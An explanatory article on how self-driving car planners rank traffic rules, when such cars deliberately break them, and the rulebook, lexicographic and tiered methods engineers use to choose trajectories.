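# Prioritized rule hierarchies and deliberate traffic-law violations by self-driving cars

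## Why an automated car sometimes cannot obey every traffic rule

The software that drives an automated car has to avoid collisions, keep to the lane and the speed limit, stop at stop signs, and still get its passengers somewhere. It can usually do all of this at once, but sometimes keeping one rule means breaking another, and engineers need some principle for deciding which rule to break. One such principle is to rank the rules and let the car break a lower one to respect a higher one. A car built this way will sometimes break a traffic rule by design, but the law may not excuse the violation, and other road users may disagree with the designers' decision.

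In the standard example, a van has broken down in the car's lane on a two-way road. A solid double line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. US drivers may not cross such a line in most circumstances, though *When Can You Cross a Double Yellow Line*, a guide for motorists, warns that state laws vary. The car can wait behind the van, squeeze past inside its own lane if there is room, or cross the line to go around.

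Waiting behind the van is probably lawful for a few minutes, but it leaves the car with no way to continue. The stopped car and the van also form a larger obstacle for everyone behind them, as the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) point out in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. Squeezing past without crossing the line may bring the car closer to the van than its safety margin allows, which matters if the driver is standing beside the van. Crossing the line gets traffic moving again but breaks the law, and it is safe only where the car's sensors can detect traffic far enough up the oncoming lane.

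### What the planner does

The planner is the part of the software that makes this choice. Other parts of the system supply it with data on lanes, signs, obstacles and other road users. The planner predicts what those road users will do next and looks for a trajectory, meaning a path together with its timing. For example, a car could swing over the centre line now, or make the same swing four seconds later, after an oncoming lorry has passed. These are two trajectories along the same path. The planner then works out the steering, braking and acceleration needed to follow the trajectory it has picked. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual planning horizon at about ten seconds.

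Planners generally judge trajectories by hard limits, which no acceptable trajectory may break, and by costs, such as a jerky ride, which the planner keeps as low as it can. A designer can write a traffic rule either way, but if every rule is a hard limit, the planner may have no acceptable trajectory to choose from. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a fully compliant trajectory may not exist: other people are breaking the rules, the rules as written for the car are too strict, or the car's assumptions are wrong. The van fits the second reason best, because "never cross a double line" is stricter than the rule most human drivers think they have to follow.

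### Four kinds of breach

Not every crossed line has the same explanation, and much of the argument about automated cars goes wrong by treating them alike.

A car may have to break a traffic rule to avoid a crash. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that comes upon an obstacle too fast to stop and can avoid hitting it only by crossing a double solid line. Few people would want the car to stay in its lane, and US law would mostly allow it to cross.

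The van is different because nobody is in danger and the car would cross the line just to keep moving. Human drivers in cities often cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle rather than wait for its driver to return, as Gerdes and Thornton observe. Some traffic codes make an exception for obstructions, and D'Amato and colleagues would let an automated car treat a double-parked vehicle as one. The manoeuvre may therefore be legal on some roads but not others.

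A car that obeys every rule can also have difficulty in traffic because other people expect it to drive as they do. Humans routinely exceed the limit by 10 to 15 mph. In Los Angeles and elsewhere, they also roll through stop signs when nothing is coming, a habit called the "California stop" that Claims Journal described in *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017). Google's early self-driving cars waited at four-way intersections for other cars to come to a full stop, but the other cars often didn't. Gerdes and Thornton also report that Google programmed its cars to exceed the posted limit where this increased safety. Tesla introduced a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs, which led to a recall in 2022.

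Researchers disagree most about this kind of breach, and Gerdes seems to have changed his position. In 2016 he and Thornton suggested making collision avoidance a strict rule but weighing traffic rules more flexibly against other goals, partly because society might not accept cars that slowed everybody down. In 2022 D'Amato and colleagues, including Gerdes, argued that an automated car should keep every explicit traffic rule unless a collision is imminent. Besides their legal argument, they gave the policy reason that changing the traffic code would change how strictly compliant cars drive, which legislatures can't count on with human drivers. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes says that speeding because humans speed has no legal basis, and that only the need to avoid a collision justifies an automated car breaking the law.

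The remaining kind of violation is a mistake. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), a study of British road rules and driving software, includes a road test of a BMW with a lane-change assistant. The assistant did not distinguish double centre lines from other markings, or broken lines from unbroken ones. On a four-lane country road, it would have made a lane change that took the car over a double solid line. BMW need not have decided that crossing was justified, because the assistant did not recognise the line as special and so made no trade-off.

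A violation is deliberate when the system's design selects or permits it. A designer can build a car to break a rule in order to avoid a crash, get around a van or keep up with traffic. Misreading a line is a mistake, because no one designs a car to do that. A violation that appears to serve one of these purposes can also be a mistake, since a car that speeds along with the surrounding traffic may have missed the sign.

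### Why the breach looks the same from outside

A bystander can see what an automated car does but not why. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes a member of the public who asked "Why?" after watching a driverless car go round a fire engine and park in a bus stop, with a clear road ahead of it. From the observer's account, we can't tell whether the car was looking for a safe place to stop near an emergency vehicle, as designed, or was confused.

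Developers can face the same puzzle with their own cars. In one simulated run reported in *Integrated Behavior Planning and Motion Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the car moved onto a solid yellow line while avoiding a vehicle on its right. The developers listed this as a failure, though it might look like a sensible evasion to an observer. They suggested one possible reason, which was that the part of the software that pushes the car away from lane markings was not in effect because the crossroad had no explicit marking there.

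In older programs with explicitly written goals, an investigator can read the car's intention from the code. Systems that learn from data contain no such statement, as Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) note. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* proposes a method for inferring the intention instead. The method first measures how much the car could have influenced an event, by comparing the choices that would have made the event most likely with those that would have made it least likely. It then measures how close the car's actual choices came to the first set. Strong influence and a close match together count as evidence of intent. If the influence was slight, or the choices fell somewhere in the middle, the method is inconclusive, and the investigator has to rerun the scene with changes, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who comes into view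 earlier.

The method for judging whether a car acted intentionally was developed for collisions, but the reasoning should also apply to a crossed line. It requires the car's decision-making policy and a mathematical model of the scene, and even then a single event may not be enough to establish intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which extends the analysis, adds that an agent acting at random might by chance produce behaviour that looks intentional.

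### Who counts as the driver

Whether a breach was deliberate is a separate question from whose breach it was, which depends on the kind of system that was running. A driver assistance system steers and brakes while a person supervises. An automated driving system does the whole driving task without supervision, at least under stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather.

SAE, an engineering standards body, separates driver assistance from automated driving on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle safety defects, uses the same scale in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. According to SAE's wording, reproduced in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), you are driving when driver assistance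 is engaged, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", but not when an automated driving system is engaged, even if you are in the driver's seat.

Whether a person counts as the driver during a rolling stop depends on the kind of system in use. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance, so if it rolls through a stop sign, the person at the wheel remains the driver, even though the software chose the speed. Under the *Vehicle Operators* section of the Texas Transportation Code (2026), an engaged automated driving system is itself the operator for the purposes of traffic law, and the citation goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company holding the state's authorization.

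Level 3 complicates liability because the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. In *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a late request to take over, or a late response to one, may expose both the manufacturer and the "driver" to liability. NHTSA says that in past crash reports, companies sometimes misclassified automated driving systems as Level 2 assistance, and vice versa.

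### Exceptions, penalties and priorities

The obvious way to let the car pass the van is to program an exception, so that the car keeps off the double line unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the way is clear. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) illustrates this approach with a red-light program that treats an ambulance's crossing as a mitigated violation and an ordinary car's crossing as a punishable one. The approach works well enough with one rule and two kinds of vehicle.

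The number of possible conflicts grows quickly. The British rule on double white lines, as *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* summarizes it, has exceptions for passing a stationary vehicle, bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle, and for turning into a property or side road. Each exception can also involve other rules, such as those on clearance, speed or giving way. Ten rules make 45 pairs that might conflict, and more than a thousand combinations of two or more, even before accounting for conditions such as fog. Many of those combinations will never occur, but the designer would still have to know which ones. Halder and colleagues call writing out every combination "cumbersome and often intractable" and say that planners therefore usually resolve such conflicts on the road, as they arise.

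One way to decide which rule to break is to assign a penalty to each violation, add up the penalties for each candidate trajectory, and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. Gerdes and Thornton tested this in a simulated lane with an obstacle. When they made both lane boundaries hard limits, the car braked and stayed where it was. When they replaced the limits with penalties, the car could drive around the obstacle, and they could set the penalty low in a passing zone and high where the view ahead was poor. A single total is also convenient because standard optimization methods can minimize it directly.

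It is difficult to decide how heavily to penalize each breach or delay, because the designer has to compare unlike things, such as seconds of waiting and half a metre over the line, on one scale. A weight that gives sensible behaviour behind a van may give foolish behaviour at a roundabout. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario and prone to misinterpretation. Adding the penalties together creates a worse problem, because enough small ones can outweigh a large one. A long delay might in principle lead the car to commit a breach that nobody intended to allow. Making the penalties for important breaches very large guards against this only up to a point. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some penalties are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and the car's controls abrupt.

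The other way is to rank the rules and compare trajectories on the most important one first. A lower rule counts only when the higher ones are tied, so avoiding a delay, however long, never justifies a collision. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the planner ranks the rule against crossing a solid line above the rule against crossing a dashed one, and both above its speed rules. In one test scene, the car would have hit another car if it had changed lanes, so the planner broke its minimum-speed rule and stopped.

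Ranking the rules avoids most disputes over how to weight them, but a trivial difference on a high rule overrides a large difference on every rule below it. Ranking also makes the designer's choice easy to see. Halder and colleagues compare five candidate trajectories for a car that encounters a broken-down vehicle, ranking collision avoidance first, progress second and lane-keeping third. The winning trajectory leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and returns. The trajectory that keeps to the lane and hardly advances comes fourth, ahead only of the one that crashes. If progress and lane-keeping swap ranks and their scores stay the same, the trajectory that keeps to the lane comes first.

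Whoever ranks the rules in that list decides in advance whether the car will cross the line. Halder and colleagues accept that this makes the breach intentional, and they propose that a safety operator or an automated check should approve the manoeuvre before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

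## How a rulebook ranks possible trajectories

Comparing trajectories one rule at a time is easy with three rules in a single list. It is harder with dozens of rules drawn from traffic law, ethics, passenger comfort and local habit, because people may not have decided how some of them rank against each other. Censi and colleagues, then engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, designed what they called rulebooks for this situation. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority relation that may leave some pairs unranked. The engineers used rulebooks to specify how nuTonomy's own cars should behave, although their published examples are simplified.

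### What a rule measures

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each trajectory a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for more serious breaches. The trajectory includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene, because whether the car hits a cyclist depends on where both go. Engineers can use any function of this kind, whether written by hand or fitted to data, and it can measure things traffic law doesn't cover, such as a jerky ride or a long detour.

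A rule that returns only "kept" or "broken" is easier to write, but it doesn't guide the planner once the car has to break it. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of 45 km/h. If the rule returns 0 when the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 otherwise, a car that exceeds the limit for two seconds to get clear of a hazard scores the same as one that speeds for ten minutes. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. If the rule instead returns the number of seconds spent above the limit, the planner will keep the breach as short as it can.

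They also suggest multiplying the time spent speeding by the car's greatest excess over the limit, and the choice between these two metrics can change the ranking. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and a car could drive either at 80 km/h for four seconds or at 50 km/h for twenty. The short burst is the smaller violation if only time counts (4 against 20), but the larger one if excess speed counts too (140 against 100). Whoever writes the metric therefore judges what is bad about speeding before anyone ranks speeding against other violations.

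The suggested metric for collisions with people is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The planner will avoid such a collision if it can, and otherwise it will make the car hit the person as slowly as possible.

Censi and colleagues have no category of infeasible outcomes for the same reason. Hard limits can rule out every trajectory, but the car will still follow one, even if it only brakes in a straight line. A rulebook scores every trajectory the car could physically follow, however bad, so the planner can always choose one.

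### When one trajectory is at least as good as another

The priority relation between rules is a preorder, so if rule p ranks at least as high as rule q, and q at least as high as rule s, then p ranks at least as high as s. One rule can outrank another, or two rules can have equal rank or not be comparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable part of the road ranks equally with respecting the direction of the lane, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are not comparable.

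The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of trajectories. Call two trajectories x and y, and write r(x) for the number that rule r gives to x. Censi and colleagues count x as at least as good as y under this condition:

*For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).*

Under a rulebook, trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some more important rule. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equivalent, which happens only when they have the same score on every rule. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

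In the earlier example, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. Crossing is worse on the line rule but better on the collision rule, which ranks higher, so crossing is at least as good as staying. Staying is worse on the collision rule, and no rule ranks above that one to compensate, so staying is not at least as good as crossing, which makes crossing strictly better.

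The condition also prevents circular preferences, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A planner with circular preferences could keep switching between trajectories without ever finding a best one. To prove that this cannot happen, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule. Then on that rule, either x does worse than y or y does worse than z. In either case, the condition requires a higher rule on which the trajectory that did worse does better. A loss in the other comparison might cancel that improvement, but the condition would then require another improvement on a still higher rule. Because the rulebook has a finite number of rules, this process must end, and it can only end at a higher rule on which x beats z.

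When every rule has its own place in a single list, the condition reduces to comparing trajectories from the top rule down, called lexicographic order. Suppose x does better than y on the highest rule where they differ. Any rule on which x does worse must be lower in the list, so the condition holds for x. It fails for y, because y does worse on that highest rule and ties with x on every rule above it. So x is strictly better, regardless of how the two compare on lower rules. Earlier research on minimum-violation planning used the same order, and rulebooks include it as a special case.

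### Four ways past an obstacle

A worked example from Censi and colleagues shows the effect of the unranked pairs. An obstacle stands in the car's lane, and the planner considers four trajectories, here labelled A to D. Four rules apply. The car breaks the blockage rule if the obstacle stops it, the lane-keeping rule if it crosses the lane boundary, and the clearance rule if it comes closer to the obstacle than a set distance. The fourth rule measures the length of the path. For simplicity, the first three return only 0 or 1.

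| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ends at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: passes inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: crosses the boundary by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The designers rank blockage highest and length lowest. They place lane keeping and clearance in between, without ranking either above the other.

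The three trajectories that get past the obstacle all beat A because they do better on the top rule, blockage. C beats D because they tie on everything except length. B and C are incomparable because B does worse on clearance, C does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on blockage, the only rule above either of these. B and D are incomparable for the same reason. The rulebook therefore eliminates A and D but doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past in its lane or cross the line.

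Ranking the two middle rules closes the gap:

| Priorities, highest first | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Blockage, then lane keeping and clearance unranked, then length | B ahead of A; C ahead of D ahead of A; B not comparable with C or D |
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, length | B, C, D, A |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, length | C, D, B, A |

When lane keeping is placed above clearance, even D, the longest way around, ranks above stopping at the obstacle, because blockage is the top rule. If the designers had made length the top rule, A would have ranked first because it is the shortest.

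Censi and colleagues ran both full rankings in the planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. This time they measured a clearance violation as the number of metres by which the gap fell short of the required distance. The planned path crossed the lane boundary and gave the vehicle enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but it stayed in the lane and passed too close when the order was reversed.

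They recommend learning the required clearance from local driving data, so that a car can adapt to how people drive in a particular city. They add that this can never compromise safety, even if the data are malicious, because the safety rules rank higher. That claim is too strong for the clearance rule, because clearance is partly a safety margin. Bad data would not affect the collision rule, but they could teach a car to pass a few centimetres from a parked van whose driver is about to step out.

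### Adding to a rulebook without undoing it

Censi and colleagues deliberately allow pairs to remain unranked, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little". They imagine a regulator fixing the most important priorities and manufacturers settling the rest. A base rulebook could hold the rules common to many countries, and regional versions could add to it. These additions must not reverse rankings already set in the base rulebook. Censi and colleagues describe three operations that avoid such reversals, though some preserve more of the base ranking than others.

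Priority refinement adds a ranking between rules that had none. It preserves every existing comparison between trajectories and adds new ones. In the obstacle example, ranking lane keeping above clearance kept A in last place and C ahead of D, and it also placed B ahead of both C and D.

Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. This also keeps every existing comparison, because a trajectory that is no worse than another on each separate rule is no worse on their weighted sum. The ranking depends on the weights when each trajectory does better on a different rule. Suppose the designers give lane keeping and clearance equal rank and merge them. B ranks higher if a crossed boundary weighs more than a narrow gap, and C ranks higher if it weighs less. If the weights are equal, B and C tie on the merged rule, and B ranks higher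 because it is shorter.

Whether two rules have equal rank or no ranking matters mainly when designers want to merge them. If the rules stay separate, the same trajectories are incomparable either way. But only rules of equal rank may be merged, because only then have the designers said that a little more violation of one is worth trading for a little less of the other.

A lane-change experiment shows how the weights affect the car's path. The car had to move into the left lane to turn left at a junction, but a stationary vehicle blocked that lane near the junction. One rule penalized changing lanes too close to the junction, and another penalized turning away from the lane's usual heading. Censi and colleagues merged the two rules and varied the weight on turning. When that weight was zero, only the distance from the junction counted, and a positive weight produced a different path. Rulebooks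 therefore still involve weights and the difficulty of comparing unlike things, but only among rules that the designers have placed on the same level.

Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others. It guarantees less than the other two operations. If trajectory x was strictly better than trajectory y, it still is, because some higher rule already distinguished them. But trajectories that were equivalent may no longer be, since the new rule can break the tie.

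Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier decisions. Suppose a designer adds an absolute ban on crossing the lane boundary and ranks it above the blockage rule in the example. C used to beat A, but now A beats C because A stays in its lane. Even a rule that isn't ranked against any existing rule can undo an earlier decision. If x beat y on the only existing rule and y does better on the new one, the two become incomparable. If someone later merges the two rules, either trajectory may win, depending on the weights.

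This limits the idea of a base rulebook with regional additions. A local traffic law would usually have to outrank passenger comfort and journey length. If the base rulebook already contains rules for those, the local law cannot go at the bottom, and the guarantee no longer covers it. The base would have to contain only the highest-priority rules, with all others added below them in order.

In 2019, Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, too many to rank one by one, while twelve groups make only 66. These figures come from one company, but *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving,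 also ranks groups of rules and then the rules within each group. Who should decide the order of the groups is a separate problem, and Censi and colleagues regarded only the position of human safety, at the top, as settled.

### A crash the car cannot avoid

Censi and colleagues also tested a case in which every option ended in a collision. They gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both coming towards it at 1.0 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (about 34 km/h), and they limited its braking to 3.5 m/s².

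The car cannot stop in time. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 90.25 ÷ 7, or about 12.9 m, so it would hit even a stationary obstacle 12 m away. Stopping also takes about 2.7 seconds, during which the vehicle ahead moves about 2.7 m closer, so the car would need about 15.6 m. If it brakes fully from the moment the vehicles appear, it meets the one in its lane after about 1.5 seconds, while still moving at about 4.1 m/s.

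The dilemma depends on the test's braking limit of 3.5 m/s². At twice that deceleration, the car would have stopped about 4 m short of the other vehicle. The test is a fair way to find out what a ranking does, but it isn't evidence that cars often face such choices.

In one scenario, a vehicle was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and another vehicle was in the opposite lane. The planner scored each trajectory by the car's expected speed at impact. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner chose to swerve into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. The engineers then split the rule in two and gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those caused by someone else. With this change, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

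How much worse that choice makes the collision depends on how much braking distance the swerve would have gained. The arithmetic above implies that one extra metre would have cut the car's speed at impact from about 4.1 to about 3.2 m/s, and its kinetic energy by about 40 per cent.

There are good reasons to put fault first. If a car swerves into the opposite lane, people who were where they should have been suffer for someone else's mistake. A car that keeps to its lane is also easier for others to predict. If cars always gave way to whoever broke the rules, some people would take advantage. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes pedestrians who run out in front of an automated car because they know it will stop, and argues that counting responsibility when distributing risk could discourage this. Censi and colleagues say their ordering also captures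 the idea behind responsibility-sensitive safety, a model published in 2017 that aims to keep a car from causing accidents.

The problem with a strict ranking that puts fault first is that the car cannot accept blame for even a gentle bump to avoid a collision caused by someone else, however harmful. If the rules on fault and harm were the only ones, a car would hit a pedestrian who had stepped out illegally rather than scrape a parked car. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* itself supports the opposite choice, since it also gives motorists a special responsibility to protect weaker road users. The planner would also have to determine fault in a fraction of a second, though insurers and courts may take months to do so and disagree.

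In other cases, fault does little to rank the options. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes a bus veering into an oncoming car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash, or take a path that avoids a crash only if the bus corrects its course and otherwise ends in a severe one. The bus would be to blame for either crash that involves it, so those two options differ in how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is.

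A better arrangement would put harm to people above fault, and use fault to choose between options that are about equally harmful. The rulebook format allows this, and the rule groups that Censi and colleagues sketch for an automated taxi start with human safety. But if the harm rule measures impact energy exactly, two trajectories will almost never tie on it, and the fault rule below it will almost never have any effect.

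### Choosing before the outcome is known

Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 work who is now at Iowa State University, offers a way to create such ties on purpose. Her main concern is a different weakness of the original rulebooks: they can only be used to judge a trajectory after the event. A rule scores what everyone on the road did, but the car must choose a trajectory before the others have acted. Their behaviour may also depend on the car's. For example, a pedestrian may think a car that slows down is giving way, and step out.

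Her solution is to give each rule a risk measure and a tolerance. The risk measure turns the range of possible scores into one number. It might be the average score, the worst possible score, or a score that the car will not exceed in, say, 99.9 per cent of cases. The rule then returns the amount by which this number exceeds the tolerance, or zero if it doesn't. All trajectories within the tolerance tie on that rule, so lower rules can decide between them.

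In the worked example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of people on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone stumbles into the road whatever the car does. There is a further 0.9 per cent chance that someone will cross if the car slows at all, and another 1 per cent chance if it brakes hard. The collision rule returns the square of the impact speed.

| What the car does | Chance of hitting someone | Speed squared at impact | Average score | Lower rules broken |
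|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keeps its speed, moves over 1 m | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed does, because people are more likely to cross when the car slows. The lower impact speed only partly offsets this, so the average score is nearly eight times as high.

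The rules keep the same order throughout this example. Avoiding pedestrians comes first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last, with neither ranked above the other. Wongpiromsarn shows that any of the four options can still rank best. If the designer accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed, because that breaks no other rule. Otherwise, the car brakes hard, or moves over if the lane-keeping rule allows a metre of deviation. The car slows gently instead if the designer considers only the worst case and tolerates an impact of 175 but not 225.

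The probabilities are invented, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone at every group of pedestrians would be intolerable on a real street. But the example shows that the public learns very little from a published ranking such as "pedestrian safety comes first" unless the designer also states the tolerance. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write an ordinary rulebook for judging conduct afterwards and designers could add risk measures and tolerances for planning, which would leave the company to choose the tolerance that decided the result here.

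According to Iowa State University, the series of papers on rulebooks culminated in a study in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, who all co-wrote the 2019 work.

### Counting the rules an action keeps

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted a ranking with no gaps. They objected that a rulebook with unranked pairs does not determine what a car will do. Censi and colleagues see these gaps as freedom for the manufacturer and expect developers to close them before the planner runs. Both groups agree that the car eventually needs a complete ranking, but they differ over whether the published specification should already contain it.

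The alternative uses yes-or-no requirements in tiers. For each action the car might take, a component called an oracle predicts which requirements the action would satisfy. The car counts the satisfied requirements in each tier and compares actions by these counts, starting with the top tier. In one example, an action that is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel satisfies one requirement in each of three tiers, so its counts are 1, 1, 1. A second action is safe, comfortable and courteous, with counts of 1, 0, 2. The two tie on safety, and the first ranks higher because it has the higher count in the middle tier, so its lower count in the bottom tier doesn't matter.

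Phan-Minh and colleagues also propose a very short hierarchy, with safety at the top, then freedom from deadlock, then lawfulness. In the example of the van blocking the lane, this hierarchy ranks crossing the line above waiting, as long as the way is clear. Both options are then safe, and although only waiting is lawful, crossing gets the car out of the deadlock, which has higher priority.

Counting always gives an answer, though sometimes a tie, but it ignores how badly the car breaks a requirement. A car that goes 1 km/h over the limit for a second fails the speed requirement in the same way as one that doubles the limit for a minute, which is the problem that graded metrics were meant to solve. Two trivial breaches in a tier also count for more than a single grave one. And requirements in the same tier become interchangeable, even if the designer only meant that they were hard to compare.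 In the earlier obstacle example, B keeps to the lane and C keeps its distance, so each satisfies one requirement in the middle tier. A rulebook leaves the choice between them open, whereas under counting they tie in that tier and the bottom tier determines the choice.

A complete ranking for each car does not determine what two cars will do when they meet. Phan-Minh and colleagues imagine debris on one side of the road. The car behind it can stay put or break the law by passing on the other side, while an oncoming car can hold its speed or accelerate. The car behind the debris does best to pass if the oncoming car holds its speed, but to stay put if the oncoming car accelerates, since passing would then lead to a crash. Passing while the other car holds its speed and staying put while it accelerates are both stable outcomes, meaning that neither car would gain by changing its choice alone.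 Even if each car has the other's ranking, it therefore cannot predict which outcome to expect. The cars would have to signal to each other, follow a convention, or both act cautiously.

Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, developed the tiers into a full protocol for traffic. They used ten requirements, each with its own oracle, and added a turn-taking procedure that gives priority to the car that has waited longer when two cars try to move into the same space. They proved that if every car follows the protocol, none will collide, and that in sparse enough traffic every car will eventually reach its destination. No cars collided in 100 simulated runs on each of three road maps. Between 36 and 77 per cent of the cars, depending on the map, had reached their destinations when the runs ended.

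In this later hierarchy, traffic laws rank above making progress. The protocol also ensures that every car can always brake to a stop safely and legally. Braking therefore ranks above any action that would break a traffic law, and the cars never break one. Such a car would wait behind a broken-down van, but the proofs and simulations do not cover this case because Cai and colleagues assume that no stationary obstacle stands on a drivable part of the road.

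## How a planner finds a trajectory under strict priorities

A ranking of rules determines which of two trajectories is better, but a car can steer and brake in countless ways, and the planner has a fraction of a second to find the best trajectory. Engineers have tried solving for one rule at a time, searching a network of short manoeuvres, and encoding the whole ranking in a single score that standard software can minimize. All three methods need a ranking that specifies the relative priority of every pair of rules.

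### Solving for one rule at a time

The most direct method follows the definition of lexicographic order. The planner first finds the smallest violation of the highest-priority rule that any trajectory can achieve. It then minimizes the violation of the second rule among the trajectories that achieve that minimum. It continues down the list, each time considering only trajectories that match all the earlier minimums.

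Suppose a van blocks the lane, and the designers have ranked collision avoidance first, progress second and lane keeping third. The planner first computes the smallest possible violation of the collision rule, which is zero because the car can avoid a crash by either stopping or passing. It then searches only the crash-free trajectories and finds that the car makes the most progress by passing. Finally, it keeps only the crash-free trajectories with that much progress and picks the one that breaks the lane rule least.

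This gives the right answer if the planner solves each problem exactly, but it is slow. Twelve rules need twelve optimizations, each with more constraints than the one before. The constraints also allow no tolerance. If the smallest possible clearance violation is 0.30 m, the planner must reject a trajectory with a violation of 0.31 m in the next problem, even if it is far better on every other rule.

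*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) took an earlier step in this direction by relaxing low-priority rules inside a controller. The controller treats each rule as a boundary. At every time step, it restricts the steering and acceleration commands so that the car turns or slows before it reaches the boundary. It then solves a quadratic program to find the best command within those restrictions. Each program usually took less than 0.01 seconds to solve, but a whole manoeuvre requires a long sequence of them.

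If no sequence of commands keeps every rule, the controller relaxes groups of equally ranked rules. With three groups, it first relaxes the lowest, then the middle, then both together, and then the highest. If 1 stands for a relaxed group and 0 for an enforced one, with the highest group on the left, the attempts count up in binary, starting with 000, 001, 010, 011, 100. The controller stops at the first attempt that works. The number of possible attempts doubles with each added group, so ten groups would allow 1,024.

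In one simulated scene, the car approached a parked vehicle that someone had just got out of. The controller could not keep all eight rules, so it relaxed only the lowest-ranked one, on minimum speed, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. Stopping was the best result under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. The algorithm had worked correctly, so any fault was in the order of the rules. When the researchers also relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort, the car went around the vehicle.

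They also used the method to grade hand-drawn trajectories. A trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. One hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a pedestrian, left the lane and came too close to a moving vehicle. It failed because the controller found a trajectory that broke only the lane and minimum-speed rules. But a trajectory fails even if the alternative is only trivially better, and Xiao and colleagues warn that this could fail too many trajectories in practice.

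### Searching a network of manoeuvres

Graph search replaces the infinite set of possible trajectories with a finite network. Each node is a situation, such as a position, speed and time, and each link is a short manoeuvre between two situations. A trajectory is a route through the network. Each link has a list of numbers showing how much it violates each rule. The planner adds up these lists along each route and compares the totals, starting with the highest-priority rule. Halder and colleagues mention Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, two standard methods for finding the shortest route, as suitable for this comparison.

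These algorithms are efficient because they keep only the better route when two reach the same node. They still find the best route overall if violations add up along the way, as seconds spent over the line do. Both routes can continue in the same ways, and adding the same numbers to both totals can't change which is better.

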